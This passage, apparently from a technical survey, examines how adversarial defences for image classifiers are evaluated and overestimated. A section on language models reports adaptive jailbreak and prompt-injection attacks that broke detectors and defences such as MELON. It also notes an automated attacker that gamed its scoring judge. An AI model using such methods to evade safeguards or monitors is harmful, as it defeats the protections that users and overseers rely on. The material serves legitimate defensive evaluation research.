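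Kassis and colleagues' attacks also stop as soon as they succeed, so the accuracies they report may be somewhat lower than fresh runs would give. But the two groups' results agree closely when the answer is based on many runs: 39% and 42% on CIFAR-10, and 30% and 34% on ImageNet with a WideResNet-50-2 at 4/255. DiffPure's accuracy against the best of these attacks is therefore probably around 40% on CIFAR-10, far below 70% but well above zero.

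### Does a realistic reconstruction make attacks harder?

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) give a reason why regenerating an image might offer real protection. They studied neural networks that compress and reconstruct images. A reconstruction can be faithful, meaning close to the original pixel by pixel, or realistic, meaning it looks like a natural photograph. A realistic compressor invents plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the original. They suggest that the invented detail obscures the attacker's pattern and keeps the image within the range of images the classifier was trained on.

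They tested this with CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable realism setting, placed in front of a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs under a PGD attack that uses gradients through the compressor.

| Budget | Low realism, 10 steps | High realism, 10 steps | Low realism, 400 steps | High realism, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
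| 4/255 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| 8/255 | 8.6% | 24.4% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 16/255 | 3.8% | 13.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the advantage. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version keeps 17%.

Räber and colleagues ran several tests to check whether gradient masking explained the difference. When they first raised the budget, CRDR's accuracy fell almost to zero, which shows that its gradients carry useful information. Hyperprior, an older compressor, failed this test because it still had 77.8% accuracy at 16/255 after 400 steps. Replacing its gradient with random noise gave 76.6%, so the real gradient was no better than noise. An attack through a trained stand-in then cut Hyperprior's accuracy to 0.02% at only 8/255.

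Räber and colleagues also tried stand-ins on CRDR. At high realism and a budget of 8/255, ten steps with the exact gradient left 23.9% accuracy, a trained stand-in left 26.6%, and the identity left 50.8%. The exact gradient was the strongest, as one would expect without masking. At 16/255 the trained stand-in did better than the exact gradient, which they attribute to masking at large budgets. But their stand-in attack used 100 steps and the exact attack only ten. With 100 steps, the exact gradient left 2.5% accuracy and the stand-in 8.0%, so the difference in steps probably explains the result better than masking does.

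Finally, they measured how rough the loss surface was around attacked images. Its standard deviation was 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, compared with 0.05 for the classifier alone. Higher realism therefore did not make the surface rougher, but both versions of CRDR had a much rougher surface than the undefended classifier. Another sign of slight masking is that gradients computed at a lower realism setting attacked the high-realism version better than its own gradients did, leaving 21.2% accuracy instead of 24.3% at 8/255.

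These tests suggest that realism probably helps, but by less than the ten-step results indicate. Accuracy at 8/255 was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. The benefit did not carry over to classifiers already built for robustness. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 of these, and accuracy fell for all of them, with and without an attack.

### Is randomness a real source of robustness?

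Randomness is another explanation, besides realism, for the accuracy that remains. As with any random defence, the attacker needs one perturbation that works across many draws, and averaging more gradients can't remove this constraint. Kassis and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of purification, credit its randomness for the robustness that remains under a majority vote.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, tried to increase the effect. A standard sampler reuses some or all of the previous noise after each denoising step, whereas theirs estimates the clean image and adds entirely new noise for the next step. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy rose steadily with the share of new noise. This supports the argument, but new noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, which can by itself raise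 measured robustness.

Wang and colleagues argue that the attacker's problem is averaging over purifications, because those that resist the attack contribute misleading gradients, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. When Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients, it beat the ordinary attack on DiffPure by only three images out of 256 under the majority vote, and did clearly worse than the ordinary attack on the guided purifier. This suggests that poor gradients had hindered earlier attacks more than averaging had.

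The protection from randomness also depends on which changes the attacker may make. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that alters neighbouring pixels together through learned filters, which makes the perturbation smooth and harder for noise to disrupt. DiffPure's accuracy under a majority vote fell to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet. The attack limits a measure of perceived difference between the images instead of capping the change to each pixel at 8/255, so these results don't contradict the 40% measured under that cap. However, an attacker has no reason to respect the cap as long as people don't notice the change.

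### Purifiers evaluated with full gradients in 2026

Some newer purifiers report much higher accuracy. The TARO defence of Wesego and Rooshenas denoises the current image at a low and a high noise level, giving a detailed estimate u_f and a smoother estimate u_c. It then moves the image towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

and repeats. Values of γ above 1 amplify the detail that the smoother estimate lacks. The main result for the version with two noise levels is 88.27% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but that attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient. With AutoAttack and gradients through the full process, accuracy on 128 images was 71.09%.

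A hybrid version adds a network that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like. It kept 87.50% accuracy under the full attack, the strongest result for purification among these studies. With so few images, the sampling error is about 6 points either way, too little to explain the gap from DiffPure. The larger concern is that the attack may not have worked properly. The smooth-perturbation attack that reduced a DiffPure-style purifier to 0% left the hybrid at 90.10%, close to its clean accuracy of 92.61%. The hybrid could be unusually robust, or the attack could still have lacked a useful gradient. Given what happened to CLIPure, an independent attack would be more useful than another test by the designers.

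*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses more noise than earlier purifiers and corrects the output to lie within a ring around the input. This keeps the output far enough from the input to avoid reproducing the perturbation, but close enough to remain the same picture. The paper reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 and calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training. But the 11 robust classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested kept between 58% and 71% accuracy at the same budget with no purifier. Those figures come from different classifiers and from PGD, which is usually weaker than AutoAttack, so the record probably holds only within a narrower comparison.

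### Is an expensive attack the same as a robust defence?

Attacking a purifier properly can take a great deal of computation. Räber and colleagues attacked a lighter version of Lee and Kim's purifier, with nine denoising steps, on 64 ImageNet images. The attack took two days on two A100 GPUs, a rate of 16 images per GPU per day. At that rate, one GPU would need more than eight years to attack all 50,000 images in the standard test set.

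An attacker needs about 90 minutes to get one photograph past the purifier. That time is a much bigger obstacle for an evaluator, who needs hundreds of images for a reliable percentage, than for an attacker with a single target. It also led evaluators to use the approximations and small samples that made purifiers look strong. Robust accuracy depends on whether a successful perturbation exists within the perturbation budget, not on how long it takes to find.

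The computing time an attack needs can still deter an attacker who needs thousands of different images or whose target changes every few minutes. But the defender must also spend computing time on every image, including the harmless ones. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's full purifier took over an hour to process 100 images on an RTX 3090 graphics card, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds and the classifier itself took 0.5. Lee and Kim's purifier would therefore add more than half a minute per image to a service that purified every upload, or every screen that an AI agent reads.

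Designers therefore have good reason to make purifiers faster, which also makes them easier to attack. Nguyen and colleagues cut the time per ImageNet image from 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier to 1.08 seconds, on the same processor. Their purifier needs 29 steps, few enough to make backpropagation through all of them practical.

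## How to tell whether an adaptive attack was strong enough

DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 70% to about 40% because attacks improved, with no change to the defence. Any other measured score could fall in the same way, because a failed attack may have been too weak. The score is therefore only an upper bound on the defence's true accuracy under attack, and the evaluator has to keep trying stronger attacks until there is good reason to think the measured score won't go much lower.

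Running several attacks tightens the bound, provided the evaluator combines them image by image. If A is the set of attacks and a(x) is the image that attack a makes from x, then on the tested images

RA ≤ mean over x of [ min over a in A of 1{ f(g(a(x))) = y } ] ≤ min over a in A of [ mean over x of 1{ f(g(a(x))) = y } ]

The middle expression counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack, while the last one reports the best single attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with a reported robust accuracy of 58.6%. The individual attacks reduced accuracy to 64.2%, 59.1%, 33.6% and 31.2%, but only 29.4% of images survived all four, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. For a random defence, each of these scores has to come from fresh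 random draws.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

A failing attack often gives impossible or implausible results. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist of such signs from flawed evaluations. The following checks matter most for input transformations.

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | Accuracy reaches 0% | The attack is not optimising properly |
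| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy never rises | The attack is not optimising properly |
| Double the steps and add random starts | Accuracy barely changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare many steps with one | Many steps do better | Wrong step size or poor gradients |
| Compare with attacks that use no gradients | Gradients do better on nearly every image | Gradient masking |
| Transfer perturbations from a similar model | The direct attack does better | Poor gradients through the defence |
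| Compare with an attack that ignores the defence | The adaptive attack does clearly better | The attack is badly adapted |
| Fix the random draw | The attack succeeds | Something other than randomness is blocking it |

The budget checks follow from the definition of a budget. A budget of 8/255 includes every perturbation within 4/255, so worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

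Tramèr and colleagues found this sign of a weak attack in a defence that combines many small classifiers through an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of half the pixel range was far too high, though its designers cited the drop to that level as evidence against gradient masking. The defence applied a sigmoid and then several logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and changed the loss, which cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class from five random starts cut it to below 5%.

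Convergence is harder to establish. For another ensemble of networks, the designers reported 48% accuracy against attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. More steps made no further difference, so the attack would have passed the doubling check. But three restarts per image lowered accuracy to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, then reduced it to 0% after a few repeats. A flat curve shows only that one attack has stopped improving, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommend attacks that differ in kind. PGD and the iterated fast gradient sign method are nearly identical, so running both adds little.

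Comparison with gradient-free attacks suggested gradient masking in a network whose activation function is discontinuous. Croce and Hein's gradient-based attacks left at least 32.3% accuracy, while Square Attack, a random search without gradients, left 20.4%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the gradient by averaging it over random perturbations of the image, which reduced accuracy on an adversarially trained version of the network to 0.16%.

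Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it. DiffPure passed, but later attacks with better gradients lowered its score considerably. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomised models, so their failure is weak evidence that random resizing or purification works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't normally refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

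An adaptive attack may also be too weak if it does little better than one that ignores the defence. Mixup Inference blends the input with other images, giving the input a weight of 60%, and averages the model's scores over several blends. An attack that ignored the blending left 63.4% accuracy. The designers' adaptive attack, which averaged finished perturbations from runs that had each failed, left about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the blending at every step, which left 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

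Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and say that some of the strongest defences don't pass them all.

### Why earlier adaptive evaluations failed

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them without needing new techniques. They say that almost all of these defences came with an adaptive evaluation, although their case studies describe four without an explicit one. The designers generally knew about the right tools but applied them badly, often by reusing an old attack unchanged.

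ME-Net is an input transformation that discards random pixels and estimates a simple image that fits the rest. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with the identity as the stand-in for the transformation, as Athalye and colleagues had done against similar defences. They tried several random starts but did not average the gradient over different random masks at each step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the designers' result of 35% accuracy, then reduced it to 15% by averaging over 40 masks per step. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The same network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

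Tramèr and colleagues also investigated the remaining 15%. The reconstruction step barely changed the masked image, so the identity was a poor approximation of the whole transformation, but using the exact gradient for the masking didn't help. When they attacked the classifier with ME-Net switched off, they still couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining 15% therefore seems to come from training the network on masked images, and little from transforming the input at test time.

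*The Odds are Odd* tested its defence with an attack that averaged over randomness but used an unsuitable loss. The defence adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the model's scores shift suspiciously towards another class. PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong answer, which the detector can recognise. Attacks that look for the smallest change, such as DeepFool, produce images that noise easily moves back to the original class. Adding EOT to PGD made the perturbation remain effective under noise, but the model was still too confident in the wrong answer.

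Tramèr and colleagues used one simple loss instead. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and looked for a perturbed image x′ that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the model's vector of scores. The result looks to the detector like a normal image of the wrong class. At 8/255, the defence had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. With EOT applied to the new loss, it caught none.

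A loss should also rise only when the attack gets closer to success. One defence used a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. Its designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the others, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

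They stopped there because doubling the steps and using ten random starts gained only about one more percentage point. The defence also had no obvious source of gradient masking, and their attack was simple, which made a hidden mistake less likely. Their decision to stop was still a judgement, but it had much better support than a single failed run of PGD. In the evaluation of another detector, by contrast, the attack combined four loss terms that were hard to balance. Two standard losses gave success rates of 8.5% and 32%, although their rates usually differ by only a few points. The cause was a PGD implementation that neither took the sign of the gradient nor normalised it.

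### Defences that optimise for every input

Some defences run their own optimisation for each image they receive. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of these on CIFAR-10. Seven adjust the image and two adjust the network's internal workings. They also measured the underlying model without the defence, which shows how much the defence contributes. The table gives accuracy at 8/255, except for the activation-correcting defence, which they tested at 2/255. The last column compares running time with the underlying model's.

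| What the defence does | Earlier result | Re-measured | Model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects internal activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the model's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
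| Makes altered copies of the image give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Adjusts the image with one gradient step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes the image look unattacked to another network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure learned from natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

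Four defences scored below the model they were meant to protect, three of them by only one or two points. Croce and colleagues describe the gains from the other defences as minor. That seems too harsh for the generative purifier, which raised accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but adversarially trained models do considerably better and run in a fraction of the time.

Some of the original scores came from an easily missed feature of AutoAttack, which returns the unperturbed image when it can't fool a model. The original evaluation of the stable-layer defence used AutoAttack on an ordinary network that was already about 54% robust, then tested the defended network on the resulting images, so more than half of the test images were clean. In Croce and colleagues' version of this test, the defended network's accuracy was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% when they transferred the highest-loss perturbation for every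 image, including those that hadn't fooled the original network.

The confidence-raising defence shows why comparison with the undefended model is so useful. Making a model more confident in the answer it has already chosen can only flatten the loss and make gradients less informative; it can't correct the answer. An attack that used only the final labels left 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence. Perturbations transferred from the undefended model lowered accuracy further, to 63.7%, so the figure in the table is not the lowest available.

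### What AutoAttack catches and misses

AutoAttack automates much of the tuning that evaluators often get wrong. It contains two versions of PGD, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack. Both PGD versions start with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and resume from the best point they have found.

One of the two versions also replaces the usual cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model gives its top three classes scores of 10, 9 and 8, with the right answer first. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change any answer, but it raises the model's stated probability for the right answer from about 67% to 99.995%, and the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. Croce and Hein therefore use

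DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_y is the score of the right answer, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. DLR, the difference of logits ratio, is −0.5 in both cases. The choice of loss can decide the result. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% accuracy and PGD with a targeted version of DLR left 0%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without randomness. For all but one, it gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used 180 restarts. AutoAttack is therefore very good at detecting badly tuned attacks on ordinary networks.

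AutoAttack is less reliable against input transformations. On the network with the discontinuous activation, it left accuracy at 18.5%, while an attack built for that defence reduced it to almost zero. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Their version for random defences averages 20 gradients per step, but it does not provide a differentiable approximation of JPEG's rounding or correct the wrong gradients that a purifier can produce.

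According to Croce and colleagues, RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, excludes models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that run an optimisation during inference. These rules exclude most input-transformation defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that, for accepted models, the leaderboard lists accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy known from any attack. The paper also proposes AutoAE, which automatically searches for a good combination of attacks. But AutoAE builds its combinations from AutoAttack's components, so running it is unlikely to reveal that a defence needs a new gradient approximation.

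### The same problem in language-model defences

Designers of defences for language models repeated many of these mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to obtain forbidden output, and prompt injections, in which third-party text redirects the model. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed collections of old attacks or generic automated ones, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

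The defences fell into four groups. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some screen text with a separate detector, and some rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work, choosing from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human red-teamers.

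The table compares the success rates of fixed attacks and the evolutionary search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents that use tools. Fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
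| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent again with a different request) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The results in the GPT-5 Mini column favour the attacker less strongly than the paper's headline of success rates above 90% for most defences. Spotlighting, for example, lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. But the search made only one attempt per case, with up to 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect parallel attempts to raise its success rate.

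Other defences failed more completely. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with a reported 2%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in all tested cases against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which also rely on training, and 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised protective prompt. Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key, was reported to miss almost no attacks, but reinforcement learning bypassed it every time.

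More than 500 people took part in a red-teaming competition with $20,000 in prizes. On each of the 29 scenarios used in both the competition and the automated search, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's attempts against a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Human attackers matter more for text than for image classification because gradient methods remain unreliable for text. For images, these methods find perturbations that nobody could design by hand.

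Success is also harder to measure for text. A misclassified image is easy to count, but many language-model tests use another model to judge whether a reply is harmful. An attack can fool the judge without achieving its goal. Nasr and colleagues saw their automated attacker exploit its scoring rule in this way, so they checked attacks scored as successful by hand.

### Can AI systems build the attack?

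In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because every defence had needed its own analysis. Nasr and colleagues provide evidence that AI can now do part of that work. For the reinforcement-learning attacks, they gave the attacking model the methods section of each defence's paper and let it learn from repeated attempts. Against Data Sentinel, the model made little progress at first, then found a few partial successes and improved rapidly. An evaluator who had stopped before then would have wrongly concluded that the defence was robust, when the model was only learning slowly.

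The attack on MELON tests adaptation more directly. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. Given MELON's paper and implementation, the search soon found attacks that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. The language model used in the search found how to exploit the design, although people had built the search and its scoring system.

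To attack an image defence, an agent usually has to read research code, find where the gradient fails and write a working replacement. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language-model agents can do this without help. A program can check whether an attack succeeded by measuring accuracy on the attacked images. The paper describes the task as about the right difficulty for the models of early 2025, so current agents can probably do more. Evaluators can use such agents to look for mistakes that a fixed attack package would miss.

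## Why a stronger setting costs utility and availability

When an adaptive attack gets through a defence, the designer can raise the strength setting. The stronger setting damages every image more, including the majority that come from people who aren't attacking anything.

### What users lose

Utility is how well the defended system does its job when nobody attacks it. If each input has one right answer, utility is the clean accuracy at strength setting s:

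U(s) = P[ f(g_s(x)) = y ]

Clean cost is the drop in that accuracy when the defender switches the defence on:

C(s) = P[ f(x) = y ] − U(s)

Availability is the share of legitimate requests that get a correct answer in time. A defence reduces it by lowering accuracy on clean inputs, refusing requests or delaying answers. Suppose an undefended model answers 900 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly and the defended model answers 870, a drop of 3 percentage points. If a filter refuses 20 of those 870 requests and another 30 of them are answered too late to be useful, 820 remain and availability is 82%.

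Clean cost is the share of clean requests whose answers the defence spoils, minus the share whose answers it corrects. A clean cost of 3 points on 1,000 requests might mean that the defence spoiled 30 answers and corrected none, or that it spoiled 80 and corrected 50. Clean cost can also be negative. With one purifier that Lin and colleagues tested, the model answered slightly more clean questions correctly than without a defence, though the difference was within sampling error.

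The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline. If the developer retrains the model to suit the defence, the right comparison is with the ordinary model that users would otherwise have had. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, points out that papers on adversarially trained models rarely make this comparison. A reader who learns only that a robust model has 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10.

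### The midpoint argument

Suppose that a defence worked perfectly, so that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every image x that users send and every perturbation δ within the budget ε. Take two of those images, a and b, that differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. Their midpoint m = (a + b)/2 is within ε of both, so

g(a) = g(m) = g(b)

The model receives the same input for a and b, so it treats them alike. If they need different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and retraining can't fix this because the difference never reaches the model. The midpoint doesn't have to be an image anyone would send.

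With a budget of 8/255, the argument covers images up to 16 levels apart. A white page has pixel values of 255, and a pale watermark might have values of 240, a difference of 15. A perfect defence would therefore turn a page with the watermark "PAID", a page with the watermark "VOID" and a page with no watermark into the same image. With a budget of 64/255, the limit is 128 levels, which covers mid-grey text that most people can read easily.

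The argument also applies to a chain of small changes. Lightening black text on a white page by 16 levels at a time leaves the page blank after 16 steps. If the defence is perfect for every page in the series, each page gives the same output as the next, so the black text and the blank page give the same output. A defence that preserves black text must therefore be imperfect for at least one page in the series, and a perturbation of that page within the budget can change what the model receives.

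This argument doesn't prove that every useful defence is easy to attack. A change in the model's input may not change its answer, and the page where the defence fails may be one that users rarely send. Real transformations also only approximate the perfect case. Rounding merges some nearby values but pushes others apart, as the earlier quantiser example showed. Blur makes a faint line fainter without removing it, so a model trained on blurred images might still read the line, and might still respond to what remains of an attacker's pattern. The argument shows which pairs of images are at risk, but not how many points of accuracy a model will lose under a particular blur.

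It also leaves out some of the damage that real transformations do. The maximum norm measures contrast regardless of size, so even a tiny, crisp black decimal point differs from white paper by 255 levels. A defence could in principle remove every perturbation of 8/255 and keep the decimal point, but a wide blur removes the decimal point too. Perfect protection requires losing faint text, but a better transformation could avoid losing small, sharp text. Lin and colleagues' purifier, for example, reduced reading accuracy far less when they ran it at the photograph's full resolution than when they shrank the photograph first.

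### Noise that comes with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing makes the relation between strength and accuracy exact. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

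R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change that answer. Here p_A is the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

With only two classes, the proof is short. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. Among all models that give answer A on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, it gives answer A with probability

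Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The worst possible model's probability of answering A stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the real model also answers A. The proof needs no assumption about the network and doesn't depend on any attack having failed, so a better attack can't overturn it.

More noise increases σ but usually lowers p_A, because the noisy copies are harder to classify. If p_A is 90% at σ = 0.25, the two-class radius is 0.32. If doubling the noise lowers p_A to 70%, the radius shrinks to 0.26. A stronger setting can therefore give less protection on an image the model no longer classifies reliably.

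Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and reported the best noise level for each length of perturbation. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classified correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation up to the length shown would change the answer.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at the lengths this level suits best |
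|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at length 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at length 1.0, 19% at length 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at length 3.0 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% right, so the loss in clean accuracy rises from about 9 points to 19 and then 32. The guaranteed lengths are also small compared with the usual budget. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image by 8/255 has a length of about 12.2, four times the largest in the table. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, a guarantee of length 0.5 covers only about a third of one level per value.

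Measuring changes by Euclidean length makes small details vulnerable in a way that the maximum norm doesn't. Adding a black dot of 2×2 pixels to a white background changes 12 values, three per pixel, by 1.0 each, which gives a Euclidean length of about 3.5. By the midpoint argument, a classifier that gives different answers with and without the dot can't have a guaranteed radius above about 1.7 on both images. If the dot is a decimal point in a price, a classifier whose noise level is chosen for larger guarantees must sometimes miss it.

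The figures in the table date from 2019, and later methods did better. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that enlarged the guaranteed radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training, and other work that optimised the noise level or used noise of other shapes. It also cites negative results on the limits of smoothing.

### When the model learns to ignore the transformation

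Training the model on transformed images is the usual way to recover clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that for random transformations this also removes the protection. They call a classifier F invariant if F(g_r(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every random draw r. If the classifier is invariant, the defended system gives the same answers as the undefended one, so the attacker can ignore the defence.

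They illustrate this with a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, which shifts the classes and makes them overlap more. The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can move x by 0.5 and a defence whose noise has the same spread as the data.

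| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Defence added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier adjusted to the shift | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack. By that measure, the defence helps until the classifier adapts to it. As a share of all inputs, however, accuracy under attack is never higher with the defence than without it. The random noise makes the classifier fail on borderline cases that the attacker would have flipped anyway, so they are left out of the second column. The example is unfavourable to any defence, because classifying by the sign of x is already the most robust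 rule available, but it shows how a defence can seem to add robustness by causing errors.

Their experiments on Imagenette, with a budget of 8/255, followed the same pattern. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to a ResNet-34 that was 96.9% accurate on clean images. Fine-tuning on transformed images brought the defended network's clean accuracy back above 90%, and attack success then rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, an attacker could almost never force a chosen wrong answer before fine-tuning, but succeeded much more often afterwards.

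The invariance result means that a fully adapted model gains nothing from the transformation at test time, but the model itself may still be robust, depending on what it learned in training. The result is therefore compatible with randomised smoothing, which works only if the model has learned to cope with noise. Gaussian noise includes some movement in every direction an attacker could choose, so a model that copes with it must itself have some resistance to small perturbations. Invariance to random crops doesn't guarantee this, because a model that always gives the same answer for crops of an image can still be sensitive to tiny changes in pixel values. The earlier re-examination of ME-Net found something similar, since most of the surviving accuracy seemed to come from training on masked images.

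Gao and colleagues conclude that future defences need randomness that disrupts attacked inputs without making the model less consistent on ordinary ones. They suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as different frequency bands of a speech recording, and choosing among them at random. Because the model would need only one part to do the task, an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

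### Is the trade-off inherent?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. The other d features are weak, and each is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so each feature is almost useless alone, but their average identifies the class more than 99% of the time.

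An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the weak features so that they look exactly like those of the other class. Consider an attacked input whose strong feature is still right. It is indistinguishable from a clean input of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, and it answers the attacked input correctly only when it makes that mistake. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if p is the reliability of the strong feature and the clean error is at most e, then

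robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures, so lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the best possible robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

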